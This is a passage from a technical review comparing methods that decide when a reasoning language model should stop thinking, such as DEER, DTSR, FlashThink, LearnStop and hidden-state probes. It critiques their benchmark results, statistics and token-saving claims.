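The other comparison keeps the stated confidence score but changes where the model gives it. In DTSR-1, the program adds the request for a score to the end of the unfinished trace, so the model rates its reasoning within that trace. The token counts show that Xiang and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, and the table compares their MATH-500 results with those of full reasoning and DEER on the same model.

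| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 95.4% | 4,503 |
| DEER | 94.4% | 2,601 |
| DTSR | 95.0% | 2,247 |
| DTSR-1, threshold 100 | 94.2% | 3,254 |
| DTSR-1, threshold 95 | 93.8% | 2,457 |

Xiang and colleagues explain the difference with the saying that an observer sees clearly what a participant cannot. They conclude that a model can show its full reasoning ability only if judging is separate from generating.

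The accuracy figures are too close to support that conclusion. The 0.8-point difference is four problems in 500, and at 95% accuracy the standard error of a single run is about one point (√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.0097). Averaging three runs and using the same problems for both methods should reduce the noise, but the reported averages do not show by how much. Xiang and colleagues also tried different thresholds and checking intervals for DTSR on MATH-500, so the separate check had settings that suited this benchmark, whereas they report DTSR-1 at only two thresholds.

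The difference in length is harder to dismiss, since at a threshold of 100 the in-stream version used 45% more tokens than the separate check. But lowering its threshold to 95 cut the excess to 9% and lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 points, or two problems. Much of the extra length therefore came from how the model used the scale. It seems to have been slower to give a score of 100 inside the trace, which a designer can correct for by lowering the threshold, without adding a second prompt.

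The in-stream version stopped about 1,000 tokens later on average, whereas a model simply biased towards its own work would award 100 too easily and stop early. The in-stream version may have been worse at telling complete traces from incomplete ones, but if so, simple leniency was not the cause.

DTSR and DTSR-1 differ in more than the judge's position. In DTSR's separate prompt, the user requests the score before the trace, and scoring is the model's only task. The empty thinking block also signals Qwen3 to answer without reasoning. In DTSR-1, the prompt still begins with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The request for a score then comes in the middle of the model's unfinished reasoning, where users do not normally give instructions. Qwen3 may simply follow the request better in the separate prompt.

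A better-controlled experiment would use the same wording in both places and close the thinking block before the in-stream rating. It could also show another model's trace in both formats, to separate the effects of authorship and format.

Xiang and colleagues recommend self-evaluation, but they also conclude that a model judges its reasoning poorly while it is still reasoning. These conclusions are compatible because the same model can judge the trace as an outside reader. DTSR counts as self-evaluation because it uses the generator's own weights to judge the trace, but it presents the trace as somebody else's material.

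DEER-2 fits this account less well. Its signal, the closing token, comes from inside the trace, and Xiang and colleagues treat it as evidence for self-evaluation. If in-stream judgement were generally poor, this signal should have been poor too. The results are more consistent with the narrower claim that Qwen3 gives a less useful number when a request interrupts its reasoning. DTSR-1 also gained nothing over DEER, which was slightly more accurate than either version and fell between them in token use. On this benchmark, a stated verdict did better than token confidence only in the separate prompt, by three problems.

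### In-stream ratings with advance instructions

Kim and colleagues got better results from having a model rate its own confidence as it reasons. Before the reasoning starts, a system prompt tells the model to assess its confidence periodically on a ten-level scale from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt also tells the model to consider possible errors, gaps in the logic and whether it has explored the problem enough, and to report high confidence only after thorough reasoning.

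When the model writes "Wait", the program pauses it and inserts the start of a confidence label for the model to complete. If the label is "Almost certain", meaning a probability between 0.9 and 1.0, the program ends the reasoning. The program also requests a rating when the model stops reasoning on its own. If that rating is too low, the program replaces the end-of-thinking token with "Wait" and the model continues reasoning, although Kim and colleagues say this was infrequent.

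They tested three models with about 32 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond, and averaged three runs.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | In-stream self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.8%, 9,260 tokens | 77.5%, 7,529 tokens | 79.2%, 7,512 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3%, 8,148 tokens | 78.8%, 5,630 tokens | 81.3%, 6,624 tokens |
| R1-Distill-32B | 66.8%, 7,057 tokens | 68.2%, 5,778 tokens | 67.4%, 5,387 tokens |

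In-stream self-rating used 19% to 24% fewer tokens than full reasoning and had slightly higher average accuracy on all three models. Compared with DEER, self-rating was more accurate at the same length on QwQ-32B, more accurate but with 18% more tokens on Qwen3-32B, and shorter but less accurate on R1-Distill-32B. Kim and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well their token probabilities track the progress of their reasoning. These results are too mixed to rank stated verdicts against token confidence in general.

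The accuracy gains also rest on few problems. Two of the five benchmarks are AIME contests with 30 problems each, and each contest counts as much in the average as MATH-500, which has 500 problems. QwQ-32B's average rose by 2.4 points, of which 2.0 came from a ten-point gain on the 2024 AIME, or about three more problems solved per run.

Xiang and colleagues also tested DTSR with Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, which allows a rough comparison. In-stream self-rating reached 94.3% accuracy with 2,662 tokens, against 94.2% with 3,944 for full reasoning. DTSR reached 95.0% with 2,660 tokens, against 94.8% with 4,489. The savings of 32% and 41% are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different prompts and had different baselines, but the in-stream method preserved accuracy about as well as the separate check did. Judging inside the trace therefore does not always work as poorly as it did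 in DTSR-1. Kim and colleagues' prompt may have helped by preparing the model for the ratings or by telling it to look for errors, but no experiment has separated these explanations.

Their other tests again show that accuracy depends on where the checks are placed. On the 2024 AIME, QwQ-32B scored 76.7% with checks at "Wait", 71.1% with checks at "Alternatively" and 74.4% with both. Yang and colleagues had found that DEER did better with "Alternatively" than with "Wait". Checking every 1,000 tokens gave 77.8% with about 12 checks per trace, while checking every 100 tokens gave 74.4% with about 91. More frequent checks give the model more chances to give a high rating by mistake, and one such rating is enough to end the trace.

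Kim and colleagues also found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Lowering the threshold from "Almost certain" to "Highly likely" reduced accuracy on the same AIME from 76.7% to 70.0%, but lowering it one level further hardly changed the result. The ten levels therefore left little room to adjust the stopping rule. DTSR also worked best with its threshold at the maximum, which suggests that both methods depend mainly on whether the model chooses the top rating.

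Kim and colleagues measured stated and token confidence at the same points of reasoning traces on the 2024 AIME and found a correlation of only 0.33. A rating in words has the practical advantage of not requiring token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. The method worked much less well with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model without a separate reasoning phase. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell considerably more than that of the reasoning models.

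### A separate model as judge

FlashThink, the method of Jiang and colleagues, uses a separate model as the judge, usually Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After each chunk of the trace, the judge decides whether the reasoning is enough for the much larger generator to answer. The same chat model did poorly when Kim and colleagues asked it to regulate its own reasoning.

FlashThink cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tokens by 77.0% on average, and the average score over four benchmarks rose from 87.0 to 87.2. QwQ-32B used 77.5% fewer reasoning tokens, and its score rose from 83.6 to 83.9. The savings were larger on mathematics than on GPQA Diamond and DROP, a reading comprehension test.

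These percentages look far better than DTSR's, but they count only the reasoning trace, not the judge's computation or any work that moves into the final answer. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the task is to find x if 2⁸ = 4ˣ. FlashThink cut the reasoning from 1,850 tokens to 137. At that point, the model had only identified 4 as a power of 2 and proposed writing both sides with the same base. It then worked out the solution in its answer. The judge was right that the trace was sufficient, but part of the saving came from moving work out of the trace and into the answer.

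Averages also hide one serious failure. When the generator was a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 61.6% to 53.5%, or by about 16 questions. The average score fell by only 0.9 points because results on the other three benchmarks improved. The same judge left DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on GPQA Diamond almost unchanged. A trace that is sufficient for one generator may not be for another, so an external judge has to take the generator into account.

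Jiang and colleagues also varied the judge while keeping DeepSeek-R1 as the generator. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges lost less accuracy but saved fewer tokens, both on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and on GPQA Diamond. The larger judges were therefore stricter, but not necessarily better at telling sufficient traces from insufficient ones. A smaller judge with a stricter threshold might have reached a similar trade-off between accuracy and tokens saved. Judges from the newer Qwen3 family performed about the same regardless of size.

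Training the judge for a particular generator was more promising. Jiang and colleagues created the training data by forcing the generator to answer after every chunk and comparing each early answer with its answer after full reasoning. They labelled stopping as acceptable if the early answer was correct or scored the same as the final one. On questions with a right or wrong answer, stopping is therefore a mistake only when the early answer is wrong and the final one would have been right. The labels take both answers into account, unlike a judgment based only on whether the early answer is correct.

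On GSM8K, training the judge raised token savings for QwQ-32B from 89.6% to 92.7% and accuracy from 92.7% to 94.8%. With DeepSeek-R1, the trained judge saved slightly more tokens than the untrained one, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The gains for QwQ-32B were larger on GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.7% and savings from 65.3% to 75.6%, but the judge had trained on the test questions. Its 994 training questions came from GPQA's Main and Extended sets, which both include the Diamond questions, and 994 is the full size of the two sets combined. The GSM8K results are better evidence because that benchmark has separate training questions.

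Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues compared an external judge with the generator checking its own reasoning in a separate prompt. Their experiments used different generators, benchmarks, checkpoints and ways of counting tokens. FlashThink shows that a small external judge can judge well enough to avoid much of the reasoning, but it doesn't show that having different weights from the generator is an advantage.

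Tan and colleagues tested several of these judges on the same models, but only on deciding, before any reasoning began, whether the model could skip it entirely. On MATH-500, FlashThink's judge never let a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model skip its reasoning, so accuracy stayed at 93.0%. When the decision was based on the model's stated confidence, the model skipped reasoning on 76.8% of the problems and accuracy fell to 82.6%. With DEER, it skipped reasoning on 8.4% and scored 93.2%. Stated confidence was therefore a poor guide when there was no trace to assess, even though Kim and colleagues found the same kind of rating useful once reasoning was under way.

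## Benchmarks that compare stopping rules on the same traces

Most comparisons so far ran each method separately, so the methods judged different traces. Because a model that samples its words writes a new trace every time, part of the difference between two methods is chance. Several groups have since recorded each trace once and applied many stopping rules to the same text. They also tested kinds of outside criteria that the earlier comparisons left out.

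### Agreement, entropy, confidence dynamics and learned exits

Dynasor and Answer Convergence decide when to stop by checking whether the model's answers agree. Dynasor prompts the model for each trial answer with a line such as "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", and stops when recent answers agree. Answer Convergence stops after a run of identical answers.

It is hard to know how many matching answers a stopping rule should require. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, recorded what Qwen3-32B would have answered at seven points of a 1,060-token trace about two people's ages. The answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109, and 109 is correct. A rule that needs two matching answers would stop at token 128 with 99, while one that needs three would stop at token 1,024 with the right answer. The second rule would save 36 tokens, but the seven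 trial answers, at four or five tokens each, would use nearly all of them.

EAT and EntroCut use entropy. EAT appends the end-of-thinking token, measures the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, and stops when this value has settled, whether or not it is low. EntroCut stops when entropy is low, which in the settings Nguyen and colleagues used means an average below 0.20 nats. That is about the entropy of a choice between two candidates with probabilities of 95% and 5%, so EntroCut is similar to DEER, whose usual threshold is a probability of 0.95.

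CoDE-Stop tracks how confidence in the trial answer changes from one check to the next. It can stop when confidence is high or when the trace shows signs of degenerating. The second condition can save tokens on problems that the model would never solve.

TERMINATOR decides when to exit with a trained classifier that uses the model's hidden states to predict where the final answer first appears in the trace, so it needs no trial answers. Thought Calibration also uses hidden states, and sets its threshold so that a chosen error rate holds on a sample of questions with known answers. PUMA first uses a trained detector to find reasoning steps that repeat earlier ones, and only then checks whether the trial answer is stable and confident.

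### The audit of ten methods

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an audit of all these methods except EAT. It also covered DEER, the in-stream version of DTSR, and Statistical Early Exit, which tracks how densely signs of uncertainty occur in the trace. The audit used five models and eight benchmarks: five on mathematics, science and general knowledge, one on programming, and two on factual accuracy.

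Each model first reasoned until it stopped on its own, and the program stored the trace. The program then replayed the trace to every method, revealing only the text up to the current point. When a method signaled a stop, the model wrote a final answer from the shortened trace. Because no method alters the trace before stopping, a replay should give the same decisions as a live run.

A hindsight oracle serves as the reference for a perfect stopping rule. The program cut every trace at up to 12 lengths between 512 and 32,768 tokens, and the oracle selected the shortest version that gave a correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on the mathematics, science and general knowledge benchmarks.

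| Method | Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight oracle | 70.3% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 85.3% |
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| No reasoning | 29.7% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Statistical Early Exit | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 84.1% | 76.6% |
| PUMA | 56.3% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| EntroCut | 57.4% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
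| DEER | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| Answer Convergence | 57.7% | 74.1% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Dynasor | 53.4% | 70.9% | 51.9% | 59.9% | 62.8% |
| DTSR-1 (in-stream) | 58.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| CoDE-Stop | 57.1% | 60.1% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 50.8% |
| Thought Calibration | 49.3% | 66.1% | 30.8% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
| TERMINATOR | 30.2% | 45.0% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 28.6% |

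Statistical Early Exit kept its accuracy mostly because it saved few tokens. The other methods lost accuracy on every model, with DEER losing 3 to 12 points. EntroCut and DEER stayed within 1.4 points of each other, as their similar thresholds would suggest.

The oracle's lead over full reasoning overstates what a better judge could gain, because an oracle with up to 12 attempts at each question also benefits from lucky guesses. This is especially true on HaluEval, a factual benchmark with two possible answers per question. On the factual benchmarks, the oracle raised R1-Qwen3-8B's score from 54.0% to 73.0%.

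### What the audit says about self-rating

Nguyen and colleagues replaced DTSR's separate prompt with DTSR-1, the in-stream version, to keep the KV cache. The audit therefore tests in-stream self-rating but not judging in a separate prompt.

DEER was 7 to 20 points more accurate than DTSR-1 on four of the five models and 1.3 points less accurate on Gemma. On Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 80.2% with full reasoning, 68.6% with DEER and 52.9% with DTSR-1. DTSR-1 was only six points more accurate than answering without reasoning.

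The threshold probably explains much of this gap. In the audit, DTSR-1 could stop at a rating of 80, whereas Xiang and colleagues had used 100 and 95 and lost less than two points of accuracy on MATH-500. If ratings cluster near the top of the scale, as Kim and colleagues found, almost any trace may pass a threshold of 80. The audit is good evidence against using that setting on these models, but in-stream ratings with a stricter threshold might have come much closer to DEER.

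### How TITE combines accuracy and cost

Nguyen and colleagues also gave each method a single score, Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE). It compares the tokens that a method and the oracle need to reach a series of accuracy targets. If a₀ is the accuracy without reasoning and a_H is the oracle's accuracy, the targets are

a(q) = a₀ + q(a_H − a₀)

for 1,000 evenly spaced values of q up to 1. To find the cost of a target, the program sorts the questions by how many tokens the method spent on each. It then finds the smallest limit C(q) at which the correct answers costing no more than C(q) tokens each make up a share a(q) of all questions. If C_H(q) is the same quantity for the oracle, then

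TITE = average over q of min(1, C_H(q) / C(q))

A target that the method never reaches counts as zero.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 40% without reasoning and the oracle's is 80%. At q = 0.5, the target is 60%. If the oracle reaches that target with questions that take at most 1,000 tokens each, and the method needs questions that take up to 2,500, the method's score for that target is 0.4. If the method's overall accuracy is 70%, its score is zero for the top quarter of the targets.

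Thought Calibration had the best TITE score in the audit, 0.468, on programming problems with Gemma. On mathematics and science with GPT-OSS-20B, DEER scored higher than Statistical Early Exit (0.381 versus 0.191), although it was five points less accurate.

A high TITE score does not always mean a method is useful, because TITE heavily rewards correct answers that use few tokens. On Gemma's mathematics and science questions, the best score, 0.406, came from a policy that stopped when DEER and EntroCut both recommended it. Its accuracy was only 45.8%, about 11 points below either method alone and 15 below full reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues had also chosen this combination for its TITE on the same benchmarks. Readers therefore still need accuracy and token counts alongside the score.

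Results were worse outside mathematics and science. The first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and function declarations, which reveal little about whether the model can solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues used the first 100 tokens instead, but DTSR-1 still lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 42.4% to 29.0%, and DEER lowered it to 37.0%. The researchers left out the agreement methods, which would have needed a complete program at every check.

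On the factual benchmarks, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy only from 52.4% to 56.9%. DEER was less accurate than a direct answer, at 46.5%, and used more tokens.

### Correct answers that later reasoning loses

Stopping late can also lose a correct answer. For each correct answer from one method, Nguyen and colleagues checked how often methods that stopped later in the same trace gave a wrong answer. On MATH-500 this share was between 1.6% and 5.2%, depending on the model. It reached 19.5% on GPQA Diamond, 17.9% on LiveCodeBench and 20.6% on HaluEval.

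Some of these reversals are noise, because a model that samples its answers can give a right answer and then a wrong one from the same trace. To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues chose stopping points at random and sampled eight answers at each. They fitted a curve on which the chance of a correct answer never falls, and simulated how many reversals sampling alone would produce. The average drop between an earlier and a later point was 1.2 percentage points larger than in the simulation. The largest excess was 3.6 points, for GPT-OSS-20B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Further reasoning therefore turns some correct answers into wrong ones, but the average effect is small, as Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics.

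Stopping too early was the more common failure for most methods. In eight of 12 such cases that were read closely, the model first stated the correct result near the examined boundary.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined 56 points in unstable traces where the forced answer changed between right and wrong. In 23 of them, the answer written in the trace had stayed the same, so the change came from asking the model to answer at that moment rather than from a new conclusion in its reasoning. This matters for any stopping rule based on trial answers. The reasoning clearly did change on one TruthfulQA question, where GPT-OSS-20B's trace first treated two options as correct, then ruled one out because of an exception involving trade secrets. Accuracy at later stopping points never recovered.

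### Reasoning that continues after a forced stop

Nguyen and colleagues checked how often models keep reasoning in their final answers by searching for stray thinking markers and words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". When Qwen3.5-4B was forced to answer early in its trace, nearly half of its answers contained these markers or words. The share was about 20% for Gemma and almost zero for GPT-OSS-20B. The words are imperfect evidence, since "actually" can appear in an ordinary explanation.

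Koh and colleagues used a stricter sign by checking whether the model later wrote a second end-of-thinking token. It did so in the following shares of answers, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | With DEER | With Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

With DEER on MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B wrote a second closing token in about 40% of the cases where DEER had removed more than 90% of the reasoning, but never when the model had closed the trace itself. The extra text before the second token was longer when the early exit had cut more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67), and it contained nearly all the uses of "Wait". The model was apparently doing some of the reasoning that the exit was meant to remove. Answers with a second closing token were usually more than twice as long as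 the others.

This extra reasoning can be useful. Koh and colleagues made R1-Distill-14B attend more to the inserted token by adding a constant to the token's attention scores. Among 99 MATH-500 answers in which the model had continued reasoning, the share with a second token fell to 19.2%, length fell from 1,678 tokens to 777, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. DEER had stopped some of these traces too soon, and the model had corrected the mistake while writing its answer. High accuracy after an early exit therefore doesn't prove that the judge was right to stop.

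The audit limited final answers to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off such repairs and lowered the scores of models that often continue reasoning, such as Qwen3.5-4B.

Even correct answers had weaker support after an early exit. Nguyen and colleagues compared four stopping methods with full reasoning on four models and four benchmarks, and asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to score, from 10 to 100, how well the remaining reasoning justified the answer. Correct answers had a lower average score after early stopping in 63 of the 64 comparisons. Excluding TERMINATOR, most drops were between 4 and 17 points on LiveCodeBench and between 10 and 32 on TruthfulQA.

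Some loss is unsurprising because a shorter trace has less room for justification. The loss does not harm someone who wants only the answer, but it matters when people use the trace to check the answer. A stopping rule for that purpose would have to test whether the reasoning is enough to convince a reader, which is stricter than testing whether the model can now answer correctly.

### Agreement under 3,520 settings

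The audit tested each agreement method with only one setting, so the methods might have done better with others. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) looked for better settings by testing 3,520 agreement rules. The rules varied in how often they requested an answer, how many recent answers they compared, what share had to match, and how much reasoning had to come first. The traces came from two models on three sets of mathematics problems, each run three times, for 18 combinations in total.

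Mo and colleagues fixed three pairs of requirements before the final evaluation and recorded them in their own code repository. One requirement in each pair was that a rule save tokens in at least 70% or 80% of the combinations. On the development problems, no agreement rule met any of the three pairs, while a version of DEER that returns its trial answer as the final answer met all three.

| Accuracy loss allowed | Token saving required | Smallest loss of any agreement rule with that saving | DEER |
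|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 10% | 2.7 points | 0.3 points, saving 28.2% |
| 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | 1.0 point, saving 29.6% |
| 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.8 points, saving 31.9% |

The count of zero is less robust than the gap between the methods. The development set contained only six AIME problems, and every combination had equal weight, so one more wrong AIME answer in one run would lower the overall average by 0.9 points (16.7 / 18), nearly all of the strictest allowance. When Mo and colleagues weighted all problems equally, the best agreement rule within that allowance saved 9.1% of the tokens, just short of the required 10%. But DEER also passed on separate test problems and on two further models. At a saving of 28%, it lost 0.5 points across the training and development problems, compared with 6.0 for the best agreement rule.

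Agreement fails as a stopping rule because a model always gives an answer when asked for one, even if it has not reached a conclusion. On one MATH-500 problem, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the wrong answer 37 ten times in a row before its reasoning reached the correct answer, 46. Early answers also depend partly on how the request is worded. When Mo and colleagues worded the request in two different ways at the same point, the two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace but only 16% of the time in the final third.

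Two annotators then examined 134 cases in which the trial answers agreed but were wrong. The model had not yet reached a conclusion in 56.7% of these cases, the answer's format had caused the problem in 18.7%, and the model had settled on the wrong answer in only 24.6%.

Requiring a longer run of matching answers made stops more reliable but gave up much of the token saving. When 12 answers in a row had to match, the rule saved 32% of the tokens, and 10.6% of its stops returned an answer that the model later abandoned. Of these 216 stops, 155 replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one, and only 16 replaced a wrong one with a correct one. When 30 answers had to match, 7.2% of stops still returned an answer that the model later abandoned, and the saving fell to 8%. Similarly, in the audit, Answer Convergence, which needed ten matches, was more accurate on every model than Dynasor, which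 needed four out of five.

Agreement between answers is much better evidence that they are correct when a model solves a problem several times from scratch, because a mistake in one attempt may not appear in the others. Successive trial answers from one trace share most of their reasoning, and therefore its mistakes.

DEER differs from the agreement rules in what it measures and where in the trace it checks. Mo and colleagues varied these two things separately and recorded the largest saving with an accuracy loss of at most one point.

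| Signal | At regular intervals | At DEER's checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Token confidence | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Both changes increased the saving, and token confidence did better than agreement in both places. Unlike most comparisons, this one separates the effect of the judge from that of the checkpoint. Token confidence is therefore the better of these two outside criteria for mathematics, but the comparison doesn't include a stated verdict.

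### Learned exits and a plain token limit

A stopping rule should also beat a token limit that is the same for every question. Dong and colleagues used such a limit as their baseline in 15 combinations of model and task. They counted a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but did not with the stopping rule, and they allowed each rule to lose at most 5% of all questions.

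They tested the rules on calibration questions and accepted a rule only if it lost so few questions that its true loss rate was unlikely to be above 5%. For example, a rule that loses none of 59 questions passes, because a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would lose none less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485). They then chose the accepted rule that used the fewest tokens and measured it on other questions.

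Dong and colleagues tested four simple stopping rules, based on confidence, entropy, a sudden rise in confidence, and agreement. Choosing among all four saved fewer tokens than the plain limit in 13 of the 15 combinations. Stopping at a confident wrong answer can lose a question the model would otherwise have got right, so the rules needed strict thresholds and could shorten few traces.

LearnStop, their learned rule, combines the same kinds of evidence in a small classifier, which uses the length of the trace, the confidence and stability of the trial answers, and the frequency of words such as "wait". It saved 22.7% of the tokens on average, against 20.5% for the limit, but the difference varied widely. LearnStop saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the limit with Qwen3 models on free-form mathematics, while the limit saved 4 to 14 points more on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice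 questions.

The limit does better on MMLU-Pro because the models get many of its questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on those questions cannot lose a correct answer, and the limit cuts all the long traces with no need to identify them first. LearnStop does better when answers stabilise at very different points across questions, because a limit must then be long enough for the slowest ones.

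LearnStop's training labels reflect this. Like the labels for FlashThink's trained judge, they count a stop as a mistake only if it loses a correct final answer. When Dong and colleagues trained the classifier only to recognise correct current answers, it saved 4 to 10 points less on mathematics with Qwen3, but more in three other combinations. This mostly supports the theoretical argument that a judge should consider what further reasoning would achieve.

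Learned exits did much worse in the audit, where TERMINATOR was barely more accurate than no reasoning on two models. Nguyen and colleagues had retrained it on competition mathematics and then used it on every benchmark, whereas Dong and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task. When Dong and colleagues moved a finished LearnStop rule to a different task, it exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. A rule set up on GSM8K lost 21.6% of the questions on MATH-500. A plain limit transferred just as badly, and setting the threshold again on the new task fixed both. But transfer cannot fully explain TERMINATOR's results, because the audit also included mathematics.

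### Internal states and prompts

Hidden states might contain information that isn't in the model's text. To test this, Dong and colleagues trained a classifier on one layer of Qwen3-8B's hidden states. The classifier saved 14.1% of the tokens on MATH-500, compared with 25.2% for LearnStop and 13.7% for the plain limit. On MMLU-Pro it saved less than both. The classifier was simple, and a better one might extract more.

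Tan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about internal signals when they compared ways to decide whether a model could skip its reasoning entirely. Methods that used the model's internal state (token confidence, entropy or a hidden-state probe) generally kept accuracy closer to that of full reasoning than methods that asked the model or a separate judge a question. On GPQA Diamond, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 47.5% with full reasoning, 48.0% when the decision to skip reasoning depended on entropy, and 29.3% when it depended on the model's stated confidence.

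But the internal-state methods had an advantage in this test, because Tan and colleagues chose thresholds for them by hand after seeing the results, while always setting the thresholds for stated confidence and answer agreement at the highest possible score. No internal signal was best in every case. The hidden-state probe separated right from wrong answers best on the 2025 AIME with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but not with the 7-billion-parameter model. With 32 billion parameters, the choice hardly mattered on the easier problems, because the model was about as accurate when told to skip its reasoning and often reasoned at length anyway.

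### Why the rankings differ

DEER passed every test that Mo and colleagues set, yet confidence-based stopping usually did worse than a plain token limit in the experiments of Dong and colleagues. One reason is that Dong and colleagues measured confidence at fixed token counts. Mo and colleagues found that regular checks halved the saving that token confidence could safely achieve. The two groups also counted errors differently. Mo and colleagues measured the net change in accuracy, so correct answers gained by stopping offset those lost, while Dong and colleagues counted only the losses.

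The audit differs from both in its thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.95 for DEER on every model, while Mo and colleagues tried 14 thresholds and chose among them on development problems. The audit also checked at every "but", not only at "wait", which gives a method more chances to stop by mistake. Small changes to DEER also affect its results. When Mo and colleagues ran a version closer to the original, it gained 0.8 points with Qwen3-8B and lost 4.8 with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

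The way researchers count tokens can reverse a ranking even when the stopping decisions stay the same. When Dong and colleagues counted the tokens each trial answer actually used, LearnStop saved 45.7% of the tokens with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, and the plain limit saved 34.1%. When they counted every trial answer as the maximum 48 tokens, LearnStop saved 23.8% and the limit saved 33.1%.

Rankings also depend on how much accuracy the user will give up. As Dong and colleagues raised the permitted share of lost questions from 5% to 20%, the better choice between LearnStop and the limit changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations.

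A deadline has a similar effect. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) compared the effort settings of two GPT-OSS models after equal amounts of reasoning. Where the low or medium setting had finished, its answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than those of the high setting cut off at the same length. At 512 tokens, most of this lead arose because the lower settings had already finished, and the differences between unfinished traces were smaller and mixed. The high setting could reach higher final accuracy when it had time to finish.

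## What a model's internal signals and stated confidence reveal

A judge that decides when a model should stop reasoning can fail because the model has no information about whether its answer is right, or because the judge doesn't extract the information the model has. If the model has the information but reports it badly, a better request or a probe might help, but neither can recover information the model lacks.

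### Reading correctness from hidden states

Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes on hidden states to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct.

The researchers collected reasoning traces and started a new chunk wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "another way" signalled a new line of reasoning. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer each chunk reached and compare it with the known solution. They merged chunks without an answer into a neighbouring chunk that had one. For each chunk, they recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token, and the probe learned to estimate from it the probability that the answer was correct. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, was often among the best.

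The tests covered six reasoning models, three sets of mathematics problems and KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. When the training and test questions came from the same set, the expected calibration error was at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. The table shows how well probes transferred between tasks for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the calibration error.

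| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The KnowLogic probe separated right from wrong AIME answers well, but its probabilities were far off, so an exit threshold chosen on logic questions would have corresponded to a quite different chance of a correct answer on AIME. The AIME results are uncertain because they come from only 30 problems.

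Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to end the same model's traces on MATH problems at the first intermediate answer whose probe score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and was 88.2% accurate, compared with 88.6% for full reasoning. A threshold of 0.90 saved 19% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every trace after the same number of intermediate answers was up to five points less accurate for a similar number of tokens. The researchers simulated these exits on finished traces in which Gemini had already located the answers, whereas a live system would have to locate them itself.

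### What a probe may have learned instead

The probe could predict correctness before the model had written the answer. Its accuracy was 79% at the end of a chunk and about 65% a tenth of the way through. Part of this early signal may reflect the problem's difficulty. A probe that recognised only difficulty would stop at the first answer on easy problems and continue on hard ones, which would also save tokens and could work better than stopping after a fixed number of answers. The exit results therefore don't prove that the probe can tell a right answer from a wrong one within the same trace. Measuring AUROC separately for each problem would test this.

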